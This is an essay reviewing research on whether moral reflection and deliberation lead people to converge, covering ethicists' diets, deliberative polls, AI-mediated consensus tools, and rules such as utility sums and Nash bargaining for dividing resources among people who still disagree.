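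Comparing philosophers with other professors is fairer, because both groups have a similar amount of education. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. Among the ethicists, 60% rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the professors in other departments.

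Ethicists are much further from the usual view of meat, but also more divided. If two professors from outside philosophy were picked at random, there would be a 31% chance that one rated eating meat as bad and the other didn't. For two ethicists, the chance would be 48%.

This could mean that reflection drives people apart, but a group moving from one consensus to another also has to pass through disagreement. A survey of British opinion on the slave trade in 1787 might also have found thoughtful people more divided than everyone else, a few decades before nearly all of them agreed. We can't tell from a single survey whether ethicists are moving toward a new consensus or will stay divided.

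It is also possible that people who dislike eating meat are more likely to become ethicists. We need an experiment to find out whether reflection itself changes people's minds. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer ran one in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020). They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article and joined a 50-minute discussion, and could also watch a related video. Afterwards, 43% of those who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity.

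A few hours of reading and discussion can move people towards the view most ethicists hold. But the students who studied the ethics of eating meat read an article arguing for vegetarianism. To test whether reflection favours that view or whatever students have just read, researchers would also need to give some of them the best available defence of eating meat.

### What ethicists and their students eat

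Ethicists' stricter views seem to make little difference to what they eat. When Schwitzgebel and Rust asked professors whether they had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, 37% of the ethicists said yes, compared with 38% of the professors overall. The ethicists also didn't behave significantly better when it came to voting, keeping in touch with their mothers, donating blood and organs, giving to charity or answering students' emails. In the published version, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) report that ethicists' behaviour matched their opinions more closely than other professors' did on voting, but less closely on charity.

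The ethicists who ate meat weren't necessarily hypocrites, because the roughly 40% of ethicists who didn't think eating it was bad could have been the only ones eating it. It is harder to explain why professors outside philosophy, who were much less likely to object to meat, didn't report eating significantly more of it.

Schwitzgebel and Rust could have missed a modest difference, however, because with groups of this size, a gap of less than about ten percentage points in who ate meat could easily be due to chance. In a replication with 417 professors in German-speaking countries, published in 2019, Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner also found that ethicists behaved no better on most issues. But the ethicists disapproved of meat more strongly and reported eating less of it.

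The student experiment has better evidence about behaviour because it didn't rely on what people said they ate. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the classes, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99, roughly the price of a meal, included meat in both groups. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% among those who had studied charity. The receipts don't include food bought elsewhere, so some students may have eaten meat off campus instead.

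The same three researchers found a similar effect in a follow-up study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021). They taught 730 students about meat and had receipts for 113 of them. Meat fell from 51% to 42% of their larger purchases, and stayed constant among 226 students who didn't take the classes. Half of the students who studied meat also saw a film with footage of factory farms, but it had no detectable effect on their opinions, so the change in their beliefs wasn't just a reaction to shocking pictures. The film may have affected what they bought, but the sample was too small to be sure.

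The students' meat purchases fell by seven to nine percentage points, and Schwitzgebel and Rust could have missed a difference that small among ethicists. If reflection has a lasting effect on conduct, that effect may be much smaller than its effect on opinion.

Schwitzgebel has suggested elsewhere that most people aim to be about as morally good as their peers, rather than good by an absolute standard. An ethicist might become convinced that eating meat is wrong, notice that her colleagues still eat it, and conclude that she can be a decent enough person without giving it up. The students might have bought less meat for the same sort of reason. In the discussions, they heard arguments against meat and also heard their classmates taking those arguments seriously, and the researchers couldn't tell which part of the teaching had the effect.

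## Deliberation experiments: what ordinary people conclude after discussion

The students who bought less meat had read an article on one side of the question and discussed it for 50 minutes. Deliberative polls last much longer and cover both sides. Political scientists survey a random sample of the population, bring them together for a weekend, and survey them again at the end. The participants read briefing papers that experts with opposing views have checked, discuss the issues in small groups with a neutral moderator, and question panels of experts who disagree. They don't vote or try to reach a joint decision.

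James Fishkin, who developed deliberative polling, wants to know what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly. A deliberative poll is therefore a modest way of idealising people's views that researchers can carry out.

### A weekend in Dallas

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States met at a hotel in Dallas for an event called America in One Room. They received briefing papers and, in groups of about 13, discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after the event. A control group of 844 voters answered the same questions over the same period without the briefing papers or discussions.

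*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) focuses on the 26 proposals that most sharply divided Republicans from Democrats. The two parties' average ratings moved closer together on 22 of them. The researchers report that the change was statistically significant on 20, compared with the control group, whose ratings hardly changed.

Some of the changes were large. Republican support for taking fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Democratic support for giving every newborn child a government savings bond fell from 62% to 21%.

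The parties often drew closer by moving in the same direction, one further than the other. Both shifted against taking fewer refugees, for example, but Republicans shifted more. Support for rejoining a Pacific trade agreement rose in both parties, and support for the savings bonds fell. If participants had only been trying to be polite, we would expect them to move toward each other. It seems more likely that both parties were responding to the same arguments, although a slant in the briefing papers could have had the same effect.

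Most of the disagreement remained. If we average Fishkin and colleagues' figures for the 26 proposals, the gap between the parties fell from 3.9 points to 3.0. The parties started out less polarised on the other 21 proposals and moved significantly closer on only five of them.

Participants also came to like the other party more. Democrats and Republicans both began at about 20 on a scale of warmth towards it and rose by 13 or 14 points. This may have helped them listen, but people also agree more easily with someone they like, whether or not that person has a good argument.

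The changes in opinion mostly didn't last. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) scored participants' policy views from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the average fell from 4.3 to 3.2 over the weekend, but was back up to 4.0 by July 2020. Across all the issues, the long-term effect seemed to disappear once the researchers accounted for the control group. But participants still voted differently from the control group in the 2020 election, which the researchers attribute to the weekend making them more politically engaged.

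Fishkin and colleagues aren't troubled by the reversion, because they want to know what people think when the arguments are fresh. Memories fade, and people go back to their usual friends and news. But some participants may also have been caught up in the weekend and reconsidered at home. We can't tell from the surveys whether people who went back to their old views had forgotten the arguments or remembered them and found them less convincing on reflection. Their answers in Dallas are better evidence of their extrapolated preferences in the first case, and their later answers are better evidence in the second.

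### Like-minded groups in Colorado

An experiment in Colorado had nearly the opposite result. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day*, put 63 people into groups with others from their own city, either Boulder, which is mostly liberal, or Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. Participants first gave their opinions privately on global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group then discussed each issue for about 15 minutes and tried to agree on a verdict. Afterwards, its members gave their private opinions again.

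The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. Discussion brought group members' views closer together but moved the cities' views further apart.

Psychologists call this group polarisation, meaning that after talking, members of a group tend to take a more extreme position in the direction they already leaned. One of the two reasons Sunstein gives is that like-minded people have an unbalanced supply of arguments. Suppose there are five good arguments for civil unions and five against. Each member of a Boulder group arrives knowing two of those for, and they all know the same one against. By the end, everyone might know all five arguments for civil unions and still only one against. They would all have learned something and reasoned sensibly, but they would have moved further from people in Colorado Springs.

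The other reason is that people compare themselves with those around them. Someone who thinks of herself as a committed liberal may find that she is only average in the group and move further left to keep up.

The organisers in Dallas tried to prevent both. They assigned people to groups at random, so most groups included supporters of both parties, and the moderators raised arguments from the briefing papers that nobody had mentioned. Participants had a whole weekend, and they gave their final answers on a confidential questionnaire without first having to agree on a verdict.

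The two experiments differed in so many ways that we can't tell which differences mattered most. A Finnish experiment that Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä published in 2015 helps a little. They put some people in groups that shared their view of immigration, but gave these groups balanced information, a moderator and rules for discussion. These groups didn't polarise, which suggests that people in like-minded groups can avoid becoming more extreme if somebody makes sure they hear the other side. Information may not be enough by itself, though, since Fishkin and colleagues report that in earlier deliberative polls, people who received information without discussing it changed their minds very little.

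The Dallas weekend is also a rough version of the test for the thousand villagers who followed whoever spoke first. With groups of about 13, there must have been around forty separate discussions. If each group had simply followed its first confident speaker, the groups would have moved in different directions and the changes would mostly have cancelled out. The average changes were large, so they must have come from something the groups had in common. That could be the strength of the arguments, or it could be the briefing papers and experts they shared.

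### Agreeing about what the choice is

Discussion can make it easier for a group to decide even when its members still want different things. Suppose three people are choosing between keeping hens in cages, banning cages, and ending egg farming.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | keep cages | ban cages | end egg farming |
| Jack | ban cages | end egg farming | keep cages |
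| Kate | end egg farming | keep cages | ban cages |

Kate puts the ban last because she thinks cage-free farms make people feel comfortable about eating eggs. Two of the three prefer keeping cages to banning them, two prefer banning cages to ending egg farming, and two prefer ending egg farming to keeping cages. This is a majority cycle, which means that whatever the group chooses, a majority would prefer something else. Whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the result. If the group first votes between keeping and banning cages, keeping them wins, and then loses to ending egg farming. Like the discursive dilemma, this can happen even though each person's views are consistent.

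Now suppose the others persuade Kate that hens are at least better off without cages, so she moves the ban up to second place. Jack and Kate then vote for the ban over keeping cages, and Ines and Jack vote for it over ending egg farming. The ban wins whatever the order of the votes, although each of the three still has a different favourite.

Their preferences are now single-peaked, which means we can arrange the options in a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Here the line runs from keeping cages, through banning them, to ending egg farming. With three options, such a line exists if there is an option that nobody ranks last, because that option can go in the middle. No such line existed before Kate changed her mind, because each option was somebody's last choice.

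Single-peaked preferences prevent cycles in the majority's ranking. If an odd number of people line up in the order of their favourites, the middle person's favourite beats every other option. She and everyone to her right prefer it to any option on its left, and together they are a majority. In the same way, she and everyone to her left prefer it to any option on its right. If we remove her favourite and repeat the argument, we find the option that comes second, and so on until all the options are ranked without a cycle.

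*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether discussion brings people closer to this condition. It used nine deliberative polls covering 13 issues, including electricity supply in Texas, an airport in Connecticut and whether Australia should become a republic. For each issue, it measured the largest share of people whose rankings fitted the same line.

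That share rose by an average of 10 percentage points. It rose by 13 points on the ten less prominent issues and hardly changed on the three that people had already heard a lot about. The increase was larger among participants who knew more at the end, which suggests that learning contributed to it and that participants weren't only copying the rankings of politicians they liked.

Participants' first choices didn't generally converge. List and colleagues' measure of agreement, which is roughly the chance that two randomly chosen participants have the same first choice, rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell by about five percentage points on average. This is compatible with the results from Dallas. Fishkin and colleagues compared two parties' average views on proposals picked because the parties were so far apart on them, and those averages can move closer together while individuals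 still disagree about which option is best.

List and colleagues' result is encouraging for anyone who has to decide on behalf of people who disagree. The decision-maker may be able to find a compromise that beats every alternative, even if hardly anyone thinks it is ideal.

But agreeing on a line is also a substantial moral agreement. Kate's original ranking made sense because she cared about what a reform would do to people's consciences, which has no place on a line that runs from less to more protection for hens. The discussion helped if she changed her ranking because she had learned something, but if she changed it because everyone else was talking about cages and she stopped mentioning her worry, the group avoided the cycle by overlooking something that mattered to her. People who reflected for much longer might think of more considerations like hers, which would make their preferences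 harder to fit on a single line.

### Letting a machine write the compromise

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that uses language models to look for common ground. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who emphasised communication as a way to reach agreement, and reported their experiments in *Science* in 2024. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

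Up to five people each write a short paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts several possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system treats these predictions as votes to select the leading drafts. The participants then rank those drafts themselves, write criticisms of their top choice, and rank a set of revised versions. This takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never talk to each other directly.

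*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports 5,734 British participants. More than 56% preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Tessler and colleagues report that groups were less divided on the question itself afterwards. They found similar results in a demographically representative British sample, where different groups moved in the same direction on some topics.

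People can endorse the same statement without changing their minds. If three people want to lower the voting age and two don't, all five might sign a statement saying that young people deserve a greater say in politics and a better education in how it works. The system is designed to find such statements. When the researchers tested its parts separately, the simulated vote contributed most to the statements' popularity. Tessler and colleagues say the statements were informative in small groups, but accept that seeking endorsement from a much larger group might produce something short and bland.

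The fall in division is better evidence of convergence, because participants gave their own positions again at the end. But every group used the same machine, so a slant in its drafts could have pushed them all in the same direction. The researchers found no statistical relationship between bias in the statements and how people changed their minds. That is reassuring, but participants could only choose among the drafts they saw, and the system did not ensure that those drafts covered the full range of their views.

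Recent critics worry that a machine like this produces the consensus it reports. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's (2025) argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with letting people work out together what they think. On Volpe's reading, Habermas never thought discussion should be organised to end in consensus. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) raises a related worry about language models in general. Developers train them to acknowledge every perspective and recommend compromise, so a model may give one calm, moderate answer when people fall into several groups with incompatible values.

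Neuman's objection applies less to the Habermas Machine than to a chatbot answering by itself, because the machine starts from what participants write and they can vote against its drafts. After participants criticized the drafts, the revised statements also gave minority views more than proportional weight. But a group that can't agree would be better off with a statement that explains the disagreement than with one that everybody can sign.

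### Asking which value is wiser

In *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman asked a representative sample of 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to three divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant to find the value behind their answer, and described that value in terms of what the participant would pay attention to when making the choice. Participants then considered stories about someone who had moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser.

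The results make up what Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman call a moral graph. An arrow from one value to another means that participants broadly agreed the second was wiser in that situation. Suppose one person thinks the chatbot should tell a frightened girl what her church teaches, and another thinks it should tell her what the law allows. Both might agree that helping her find someone she trusts to talk to would be wiser. They would then agree on what counts as an improvement, although they started with different views.

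About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair, even if it ranked other people's values above their own. So the experiment found a good deal of agreement about particular comparisons and the procedure, but it didn't test whether people would reach the same moral view if they kept following the arrows.

Comparisons like these would help anyone designing an idealising procedure to distinguish growth from damage. But majority judgements about wisdom can form a cycle, as Ines, Jack and Kate's did. Another concern is that a language model wrote the stories, and a good storyteller can make many kinds of change look like growth. A useful check would be to show other participants an equally sympathetic story about someone who changed in the opposite direction. If they approved of that change too, the arrow would reflect the story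 more than the values.

All three researchers also contributed to *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that a list of preferences shows what people would choose but not why, so it can't distinguish growth from damage. Edelman and colleagues want richer descriptions of people's values that could make this distinction, but they call the approach "still mostly theoretical".

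### From a weekend to unlimited reflection

The Colorado experiment is weaker evidence against convergence than it may seem. Its participants became more extreme partly because they heard too few arguments from the other side. An idealising procedure that gave everyone all the arguments would remove that cause, although people might still become more extreme to impress their group.

The Dallas weekend is weak evidence that people would go on converging, because someone who has never seriously considered the other side's case may change her mind a lot when she first does, and that can happen only once. We don't know whether more discussion would reduce the disagreement that remained. After ten weekends, the parties would be only 0.3 points apart if each weekend removed the same proportion of the gap as the first, but still three points apart if the first had removed all the disagreement that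 discussion could remove. Researchers could learn more by bringing the same people back several times, though they would have to keep participants from drifting back to their old views in between.

The experiments are also limited by the questions participants were asked. People can agree about a trade deal or a minimum wage without sharing the basic values that Moorhouse and MacAskill expect to divide them later. Participants in Dallas did not have to decide, for example, whether a galaxy full of pleasure was better than one full of wilderness.

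The experiments show that people's conclusions depend on whom they reflect with. A liberal from Boulder might soften her views in a mixed group and harden them among her neighbours. Extrapolating everyone together, as Yudkowsky proposed, would at least expose her to conservatives from Colorado Springs, but somebody would still have to decide how much time she spent with them.

AI might eventually allow much longer discussions. In *Habermolt* (2026), AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because even with an AI mediator, participants have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. A representative could continue deliberating for the equivalent of centuries. But its conclusions would be evidence of what a person would think only if its views changed when hers would have, and she can check that only for discussions short enough to have herself.

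## One hundred people: how to combine views that do not converge

If people still disagree after hearing every argument, someone has to choose a rule for combining their views. An invented population shows how much the result depends on that rule.

One hundred people have to divide all the resources in the reachable universe. Ninety of them have satiable preferences. They want long, comfortable lives among people they love, and 1% of the resources would give all ninety everything they want. The other ten have linear preferences, so they gain equally from every further unit of resources. Six of them think there should be as many blissful minds as possible, and four think there should be as many wise minds as possible. Assume for now that a galaxy can hold only one kind of mind or the other.

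Each person's utility, a number for how well an outcome satisfies her preferences, runs from 0 to 1. The ninety each have a utility of 0 if they get nothing, 0.5 if they share 0.5% of the resources, and 1 if they share 1% or more. The six don't mind who owns a galaxy as long as it is full of bliss, so each has a utility of 0.3 if 30% of the resources go to bliss. The utility of each of the four depends in the same way on the share that goes to wisdom.

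| Rule | The ninety | The six (bliss) | The four (wisdom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, no trade | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| Largest sum of utilities | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Nash bargaining from a baseline of zero | 1% | 59.4% | 39.6% |
| Majority rule | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Largest sum, counting only the ten | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Act only if everyone agrees | no decision | no decision | no decision |

Equal shares sound fair, but they leave the ninety holding 89% of the universe that they have no use for.

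Under majority rule, the ninety can take everything, though they might not, since they need only 1%. But Moorhouse and MacAskill warn in their Forethought essay that a majority could ban things that only a minority values, and a mild distaste for galaxies full of blissful minds would be enough for a ban. If the ninety abstained on everything beyond their 1%, the six would outvote the four and take the rest.

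If the group acts only when everyone agrees, it will decide very little beyond not destroying the resources. It couldn't even give the ninety their 1%, because each of the ten would rather use it for minds. Yudkowsky's proposal is less strict, since it depends on how strongly people object. It would probably give the ninety their 1%, because they badly want it and the ten would hardly miss it, and leave the other 99% alone.

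### Adding utilities

Each percentage point given to bliss adds 0.01 to the utility of six people, or 0.06 in total, while a point given to wisdom adds only 0.04. We therefore get the largest sum by giving every spare point to bliss, which leaves the four with nothing. The ninety keep their 1% for now, because it adds 90 to the total.

The best-known argument for adding utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. He assumed that each person is rational about risk, meaning that she values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of what its outcomes are worth to her, and that the group's preferences are rational in the same sense. He also assumed a version of the Pareto principle: if every member is indifferent between two options, the group must be too. It follows that the group must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

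To see why, suppose a group of two, Lena and Omar, values an outcome at 10 if it gives Lena a utility of 1 and Omar 0, and at 6 if it gives Lena 0 and Omar 1. A fair coin toss between these outcomes is worth 8 to the group and 0.5 to each of them. Lena and Omar are therefore both indifferent between the toss and an outcome that gives each of them 0.5 for certain. The group must be indifferent too, so the certain outcome must also be worth 8, which is 10 times Lena's 0.5 plus 6 times Omar's 0.5.

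The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Giving everyone the same weight on a scale from 0 to 1 is a further choice, and it strongly affects the result. If the four persuaded us that they cared twice as much as everyone else, so that their utilities should run from 0 to 2, each point given to wisdom would add 0.08. Wisdom would then get all of the 99% and bliss none. If we decided that a universe of bliss mattered more than 1,500 times as much to each of the six as a comfortable life does to each of the ninety, the ninety would lose even their 1%.

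Philosophers call this problem fanaticism when it arises for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of someone who thinks there is a tiny chance that killing any insect is as bad as killing a human being. If she weights what is at stake on each theory by that theory's probability and adds up the results, concern for insects could dominate nearly everything she does.

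Another objection is to the assumption that a group should treat risk as a rational person does. Suppose the spare 99% had to go entirely to bliss or entirely to wisdom. Many people would think it fairer to draw lots than to hand it all to the six. But if bliss is the better outcome for the group, Harsanyi's assumptions imply that a lottery with any chance of wisdom is worse than choosing bliss outright. The economist Peter Diamond made this kind of objection in 1967. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that the lottery only delays the unfairness, since one side will still have nothing after the draw.

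### Multiplying utilities

John Nash proposed a different rule in 1950, as a theory of what rational people would agree to if they bargained. The baseline is what each person gets if the talks fail, and we choose the outcome with the largest product of everyone's gains over it. If the baseline is zero for everyone, we multiply the hundred utilities together.

The four can't end up with nothing under this rule, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. The product depends on the percentage by which each person gains or loses. At 59.4% for bliss and 39.6% for wisdom, moving one more point to wisdom would take about 1.7% of what each of the six has and give each of the four about 2.5% more. Six times 1.7 is about the same as four times 2.5, so the move would not raise the product. The ninety keep their 1% because if even a tenth of it were taken, each of them would lose 10%, a far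 larger percentage than anyone else would gain.

Nash showed that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions. It never selects an outcome if everyone would prefer another available one. It treats people in symmetrical positions alike. Its result doesn't change if we remove options that wouldn't have been selected, or if we rescale anyone's utilities. If the four people claim to care twice as much, every possible product becomes 16 times as large and the best division stays the same. So Nash bargaining doesn't require us to compare how much different people care, and nobody gains by exaggerating how much they care.

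The drawback is that the group's attitude to risk is no longer rational in Harsanyi's sense. If all of the 99% has to go to one side, the product is zero whichever side gets it. But a lottery with a 60% chance of bliss and a 40% chance of wisdom gives the six an expected utility of 0.594 and the four 0.396, which is as good for each of them as the best division. The group therefore strongly prefers the lottery to either of its possible results, and would want to draw again if the six won.

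Ignoring how much people care also has both benefits and drawbacks. If one person is in agony and another has a mild itch, most of us think we can tell who should get the only dose of medicine, but a rule that never compares how much each person cares can't take that judgment into account.

### Which compromises people endorse

Researchers have tested which of these rules gives answers that people find plausible. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked American adults to choose the best compromise between three proposals from a local health department. Each proposal gave different benefits to three groups of 33 people, such as shorter waits, cheaper visits or extra years of life. In one scenario, the proposals cut the average cost of a visit by these amounts:

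| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal has the largest sum, and the third has the largest product. In cases like this, where the two rules pick different proposals, participants strongly favoured the product. In the conditions that included charts of the proposals, 67 to 76% of answers matched the product and 11 to 18% matched the sum. With numbers alone, the figures were 54% and 17%. One chart showed the sum as an area, which if anything should have made the sum more appealing, but people who saw only that chart also favoured the product.

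Dislike of inequality alone didn't explain why people preferred the product. Moore and colleagues compared the product with a sum that subtracts a penalty for unequal outcomes, and people preferred the product at every penalty size for which the two rules disagreed. They also preferred it to a rule, usually associated with John Rawls, that makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. That rule also has strange results in our population. It would take half of the ninety's 1%, cutting their utility from 1 to about 0.5, to raise each of the ten from 0.495 to 0.4975.

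This is good evidence against treating the sum as the obvious default, but limited evidence for the product. People who saw only numbers seem to have found the task hard, since only 42% of them chose the proposal that both rules recommended, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. The phrase "best compromise" may also have encouraged people to look for something in the middle, and they might have answered differently if asked which proposal was morally best. The participants were dividing medical benefits between equally large groups. They were not asked how to divide galaxies between moral views, or what should happen when one side needs only 1% of what is available.

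The rules also agree more often than our population might suggest. When Moore and colleagues generated scenarios at random from the whole range of benefits, the sum and the product selected different proposals about 17% of the time. In three existing data sets, including one of people's judgements about self-driving cars, they differed between 0.7% and 15% of the time.

### A parliament of views

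Bostrom (2009) suggested another model for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. She imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is, and she does what the parliament decides. Bostrom offered this as a roughly correct metaphor, and Newberry and Ord later filled in some of the details.

In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She thinks there is a 40% chance that only human welfare matters, a 30% chance that pigs' welfare matters but clams' doesn't, a 10% chance that all animals' welfare matters, and a 20% chance that eating pork is forbidden. If she followed the most likely theory, she would have the pork pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would have the clams. But each of those dishes has delegates who strongly object to it, and none strongly object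 to the curry. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably settle on the curry, although few would rank it first.

An ordinary majority vote gives the delegates of a majority view no reason to compromise. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest that delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. If our hundred people did this and failed to reach a deal, the ninety would have a 90% chance of getting everything, with a 6% chance that it all went to bliss and a 4% chance that it all went to wisdom. Their expected utilities would be 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04. The Nash bargaining division gives them 1, 0.594 and 0.396, so all hundred would vote for it.

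They would also all prefer a division of 1% for the ninety, 93% for bliss and 6% for wisdom to no deal. The parliament gives people a reason to compromise but doesn't determine which compromise they will reach. We could settle this by adding Nash's rule, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2023) do in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. They find that the rule behaves much as people hoped the parliament would. But so does a version of the weighted sum that first puts the theories on a common scale, and they consider it an open question which is better.

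Like other voting systems, the parliament can produce the kind of majority cycle that Ines, Jack and Kate faced. Newberry and Ord admit that this is a serious defect, but think it is almost unavoidable for any approach that resists fanaticism. The delegates could avoid cycles by settling every decision of a lifetime in one bargain, but that would be far too complicated to work out.

### Trading across the Milky Way

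People with different moral views can also start with equal shares of resources and trade. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) applies this idea to one person who is uncertain which moral theory is right. She divides her resources among the theories in proportion to how probable she thinks each one is, and imagined representatives of the theories bargain from those shares.

Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, describes how people with different moral views can trade. Victoria cares mainly about animals and Paul about global poverty. Paul doesn't think animals matter, but he agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they think is worth more. Even opponents can trade in this way. If Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher $1,000 to a campaign for gun control, they may both prefer to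 give the money to Oxfam instead.

The Forethought essay applies the same idea to the whole reachable universe. Most people might have fairly ordinary ideas of a good future and be content with a utopia in the Milky Way. A smaller group of total utilitarians could have all the other galaxies, so each group would get nearly everything it could want.

We can apply this to our population by assuming that the Milky Way contains 1% of all resources and that the ninety care only about living there. Everyone starts with a hundredth of every galaxy. The ninety own nine tenths of the Milky Way, which gives them a utility of 0.9, and nine tenths of everything else, which is useless to them. They would swap all their distant galaxies for the last tenth of the Milky Way. The six own 60% of that tenth and the four own 40%, so if they sell at the same price, 59.4% of all resources end up going to bliss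 and 39.6% to wisdom. Trade from equal shares leads to the same division as Nash bargaining. Unanimity also achieves much more here than before, because everyone owns something and only has to agree to swap it.

This trade works because the ninety are easy to satisfy and care where they live. The six and the four have much less to offer each other, since a galaxy is worth the same to both. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect few gains from trade between linear views like these, and point out that similar views can be the hardest to reconcile. Two people who want to worship different gods have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

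The exception is when the same resources can serve both views. Suppose a galaxy could hold minds that were both blissful and wise, and each side thought such a galaxy was 80% as good as its ideal. If they used all of the 99% this way, both groups would have a utility of 0.792, instead of 0.594 for the six and 0.396 for the four. The sum and the product would both favour this arrangement, so the choice of rule would matter much less.

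Moral trade is rare. Ord thinks the main obstacle is trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul isn't secretly eating meat, which she could check, and that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, which even he may not know. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to make contracts far more reliable. This would help Victoria trust that Paul is keeping his promise, but she still couldn't learn from a contract what he would have done without it.

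Pelc (2025) studied people's attitudes to moral trade and concluded that it could make people better off in polarised societies, although the design of the exchange matters. People's attitudes seemed to depend on how religious they were and how they reasoned about morality. Some people who think abortion is murder may find it indecent to offer anything in exchange for fewer abortions, while others may think it would be indecent not to make such an offer.

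A trade can also be bad for people who aren't part of it. If the ten bought distant galaxies from the ninety and filled them with minds, those minds would have to live with the result of a deal they had no part in. Ord thinks trades will usually help outsiders too, by the outsiders' own moral standards, but nothing guarantees it.

### The danger of threats

Ord mentions that someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. This could easily turn into extortion. In the Forethought essay's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat many of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Bob will probably think the world would have been better without Alice, whether or not he gives in.

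Threats can change the result of Nash bargaining a great deal, because they lower the victim's baseline. Suppose the four announce that if the talks fail, they will create enough misery to give the six a utility of −0.5 instead of zero. If everyone believes the four, and carrying out the threat would not lower their own utility, their share rises from 39.6% to 59.6% and the share for bliss falls from 59.4% to 39.4%, without the four having to hurt anyone.

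The utility sum gives the four no such advantage, because it doesn't depend on what would happen if people failed to agree. But someone has to be strong enough to impose the sum on everybody, because if the four can resist, everyone has to bargain again.

Threats are most dangerous when people carry them out, which may happen if the victim refuses on principle or doesn't believe the threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that on many moral views, bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, so using even a small part of the universe to carry out threats could destroy most of the future's value. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of what they have to people who are more willing. Researchers have published little about how to prevent this, partly because they worry that spreading the idea would make threats more likely.

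One remedy is to ignore threats when setting the baseline, but we would then need to distinguish threats from ordinary bargaining. If Paul says he will go back to eating meat unless Victoria keeps donating, he is only describing their deal. If he had never liked meat and took it up to get her money, he would be extorting her. The two cases could look the same to everyone except Paul. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that groups with different values would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last.

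### If the ninety reflect first

So far, the ninety have wanted only comfortable lives. Now suppose they reflect for a very long time, and each comes to hold a different linear moral view. One wants as many cathedrals as possible, another as much wilderness as possible. Each thinks everyone else's ideal is worthless.

This assumption is extreme, but Moorhouse and MacAskill give reasons to expect some movement toward it. Reflection might lead more people to linear views, and great wealth would give those views more weight, as it did in Tom's giving.

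Under the utility sum, the ninety now get nothing. A percentage point given to cathedrals adds 0.01 to one person's utility, while a point given to bliss still adds 0.06 to the total, so bliss gets the whole universe. Under Nash bargaining, the shares are equal per person again, with 1% for each of the ninety, 6% for bliss and 4% for wisdom. The table shows how satisfied each person would be by the standards she held at the time.

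| Rule and timing | Each of the ninety | Each of the six | Each of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, before reflection | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Sum, after reflection | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nash bargaining, before reflection | 1 | 0.594 | 0.396 |
| Nash bargaining, after reflection | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

It therefore matters a lot whether we combine people's preferences before or after extrapolating them. Under Nash bargaining, the ten would want to make a binding deal as early as possible, while the ninety would still accept 1%. The ninety would think this a wonderful deal when they signed it, but after reflecting they would see that they had given away 89% of the universe for almost nothing.

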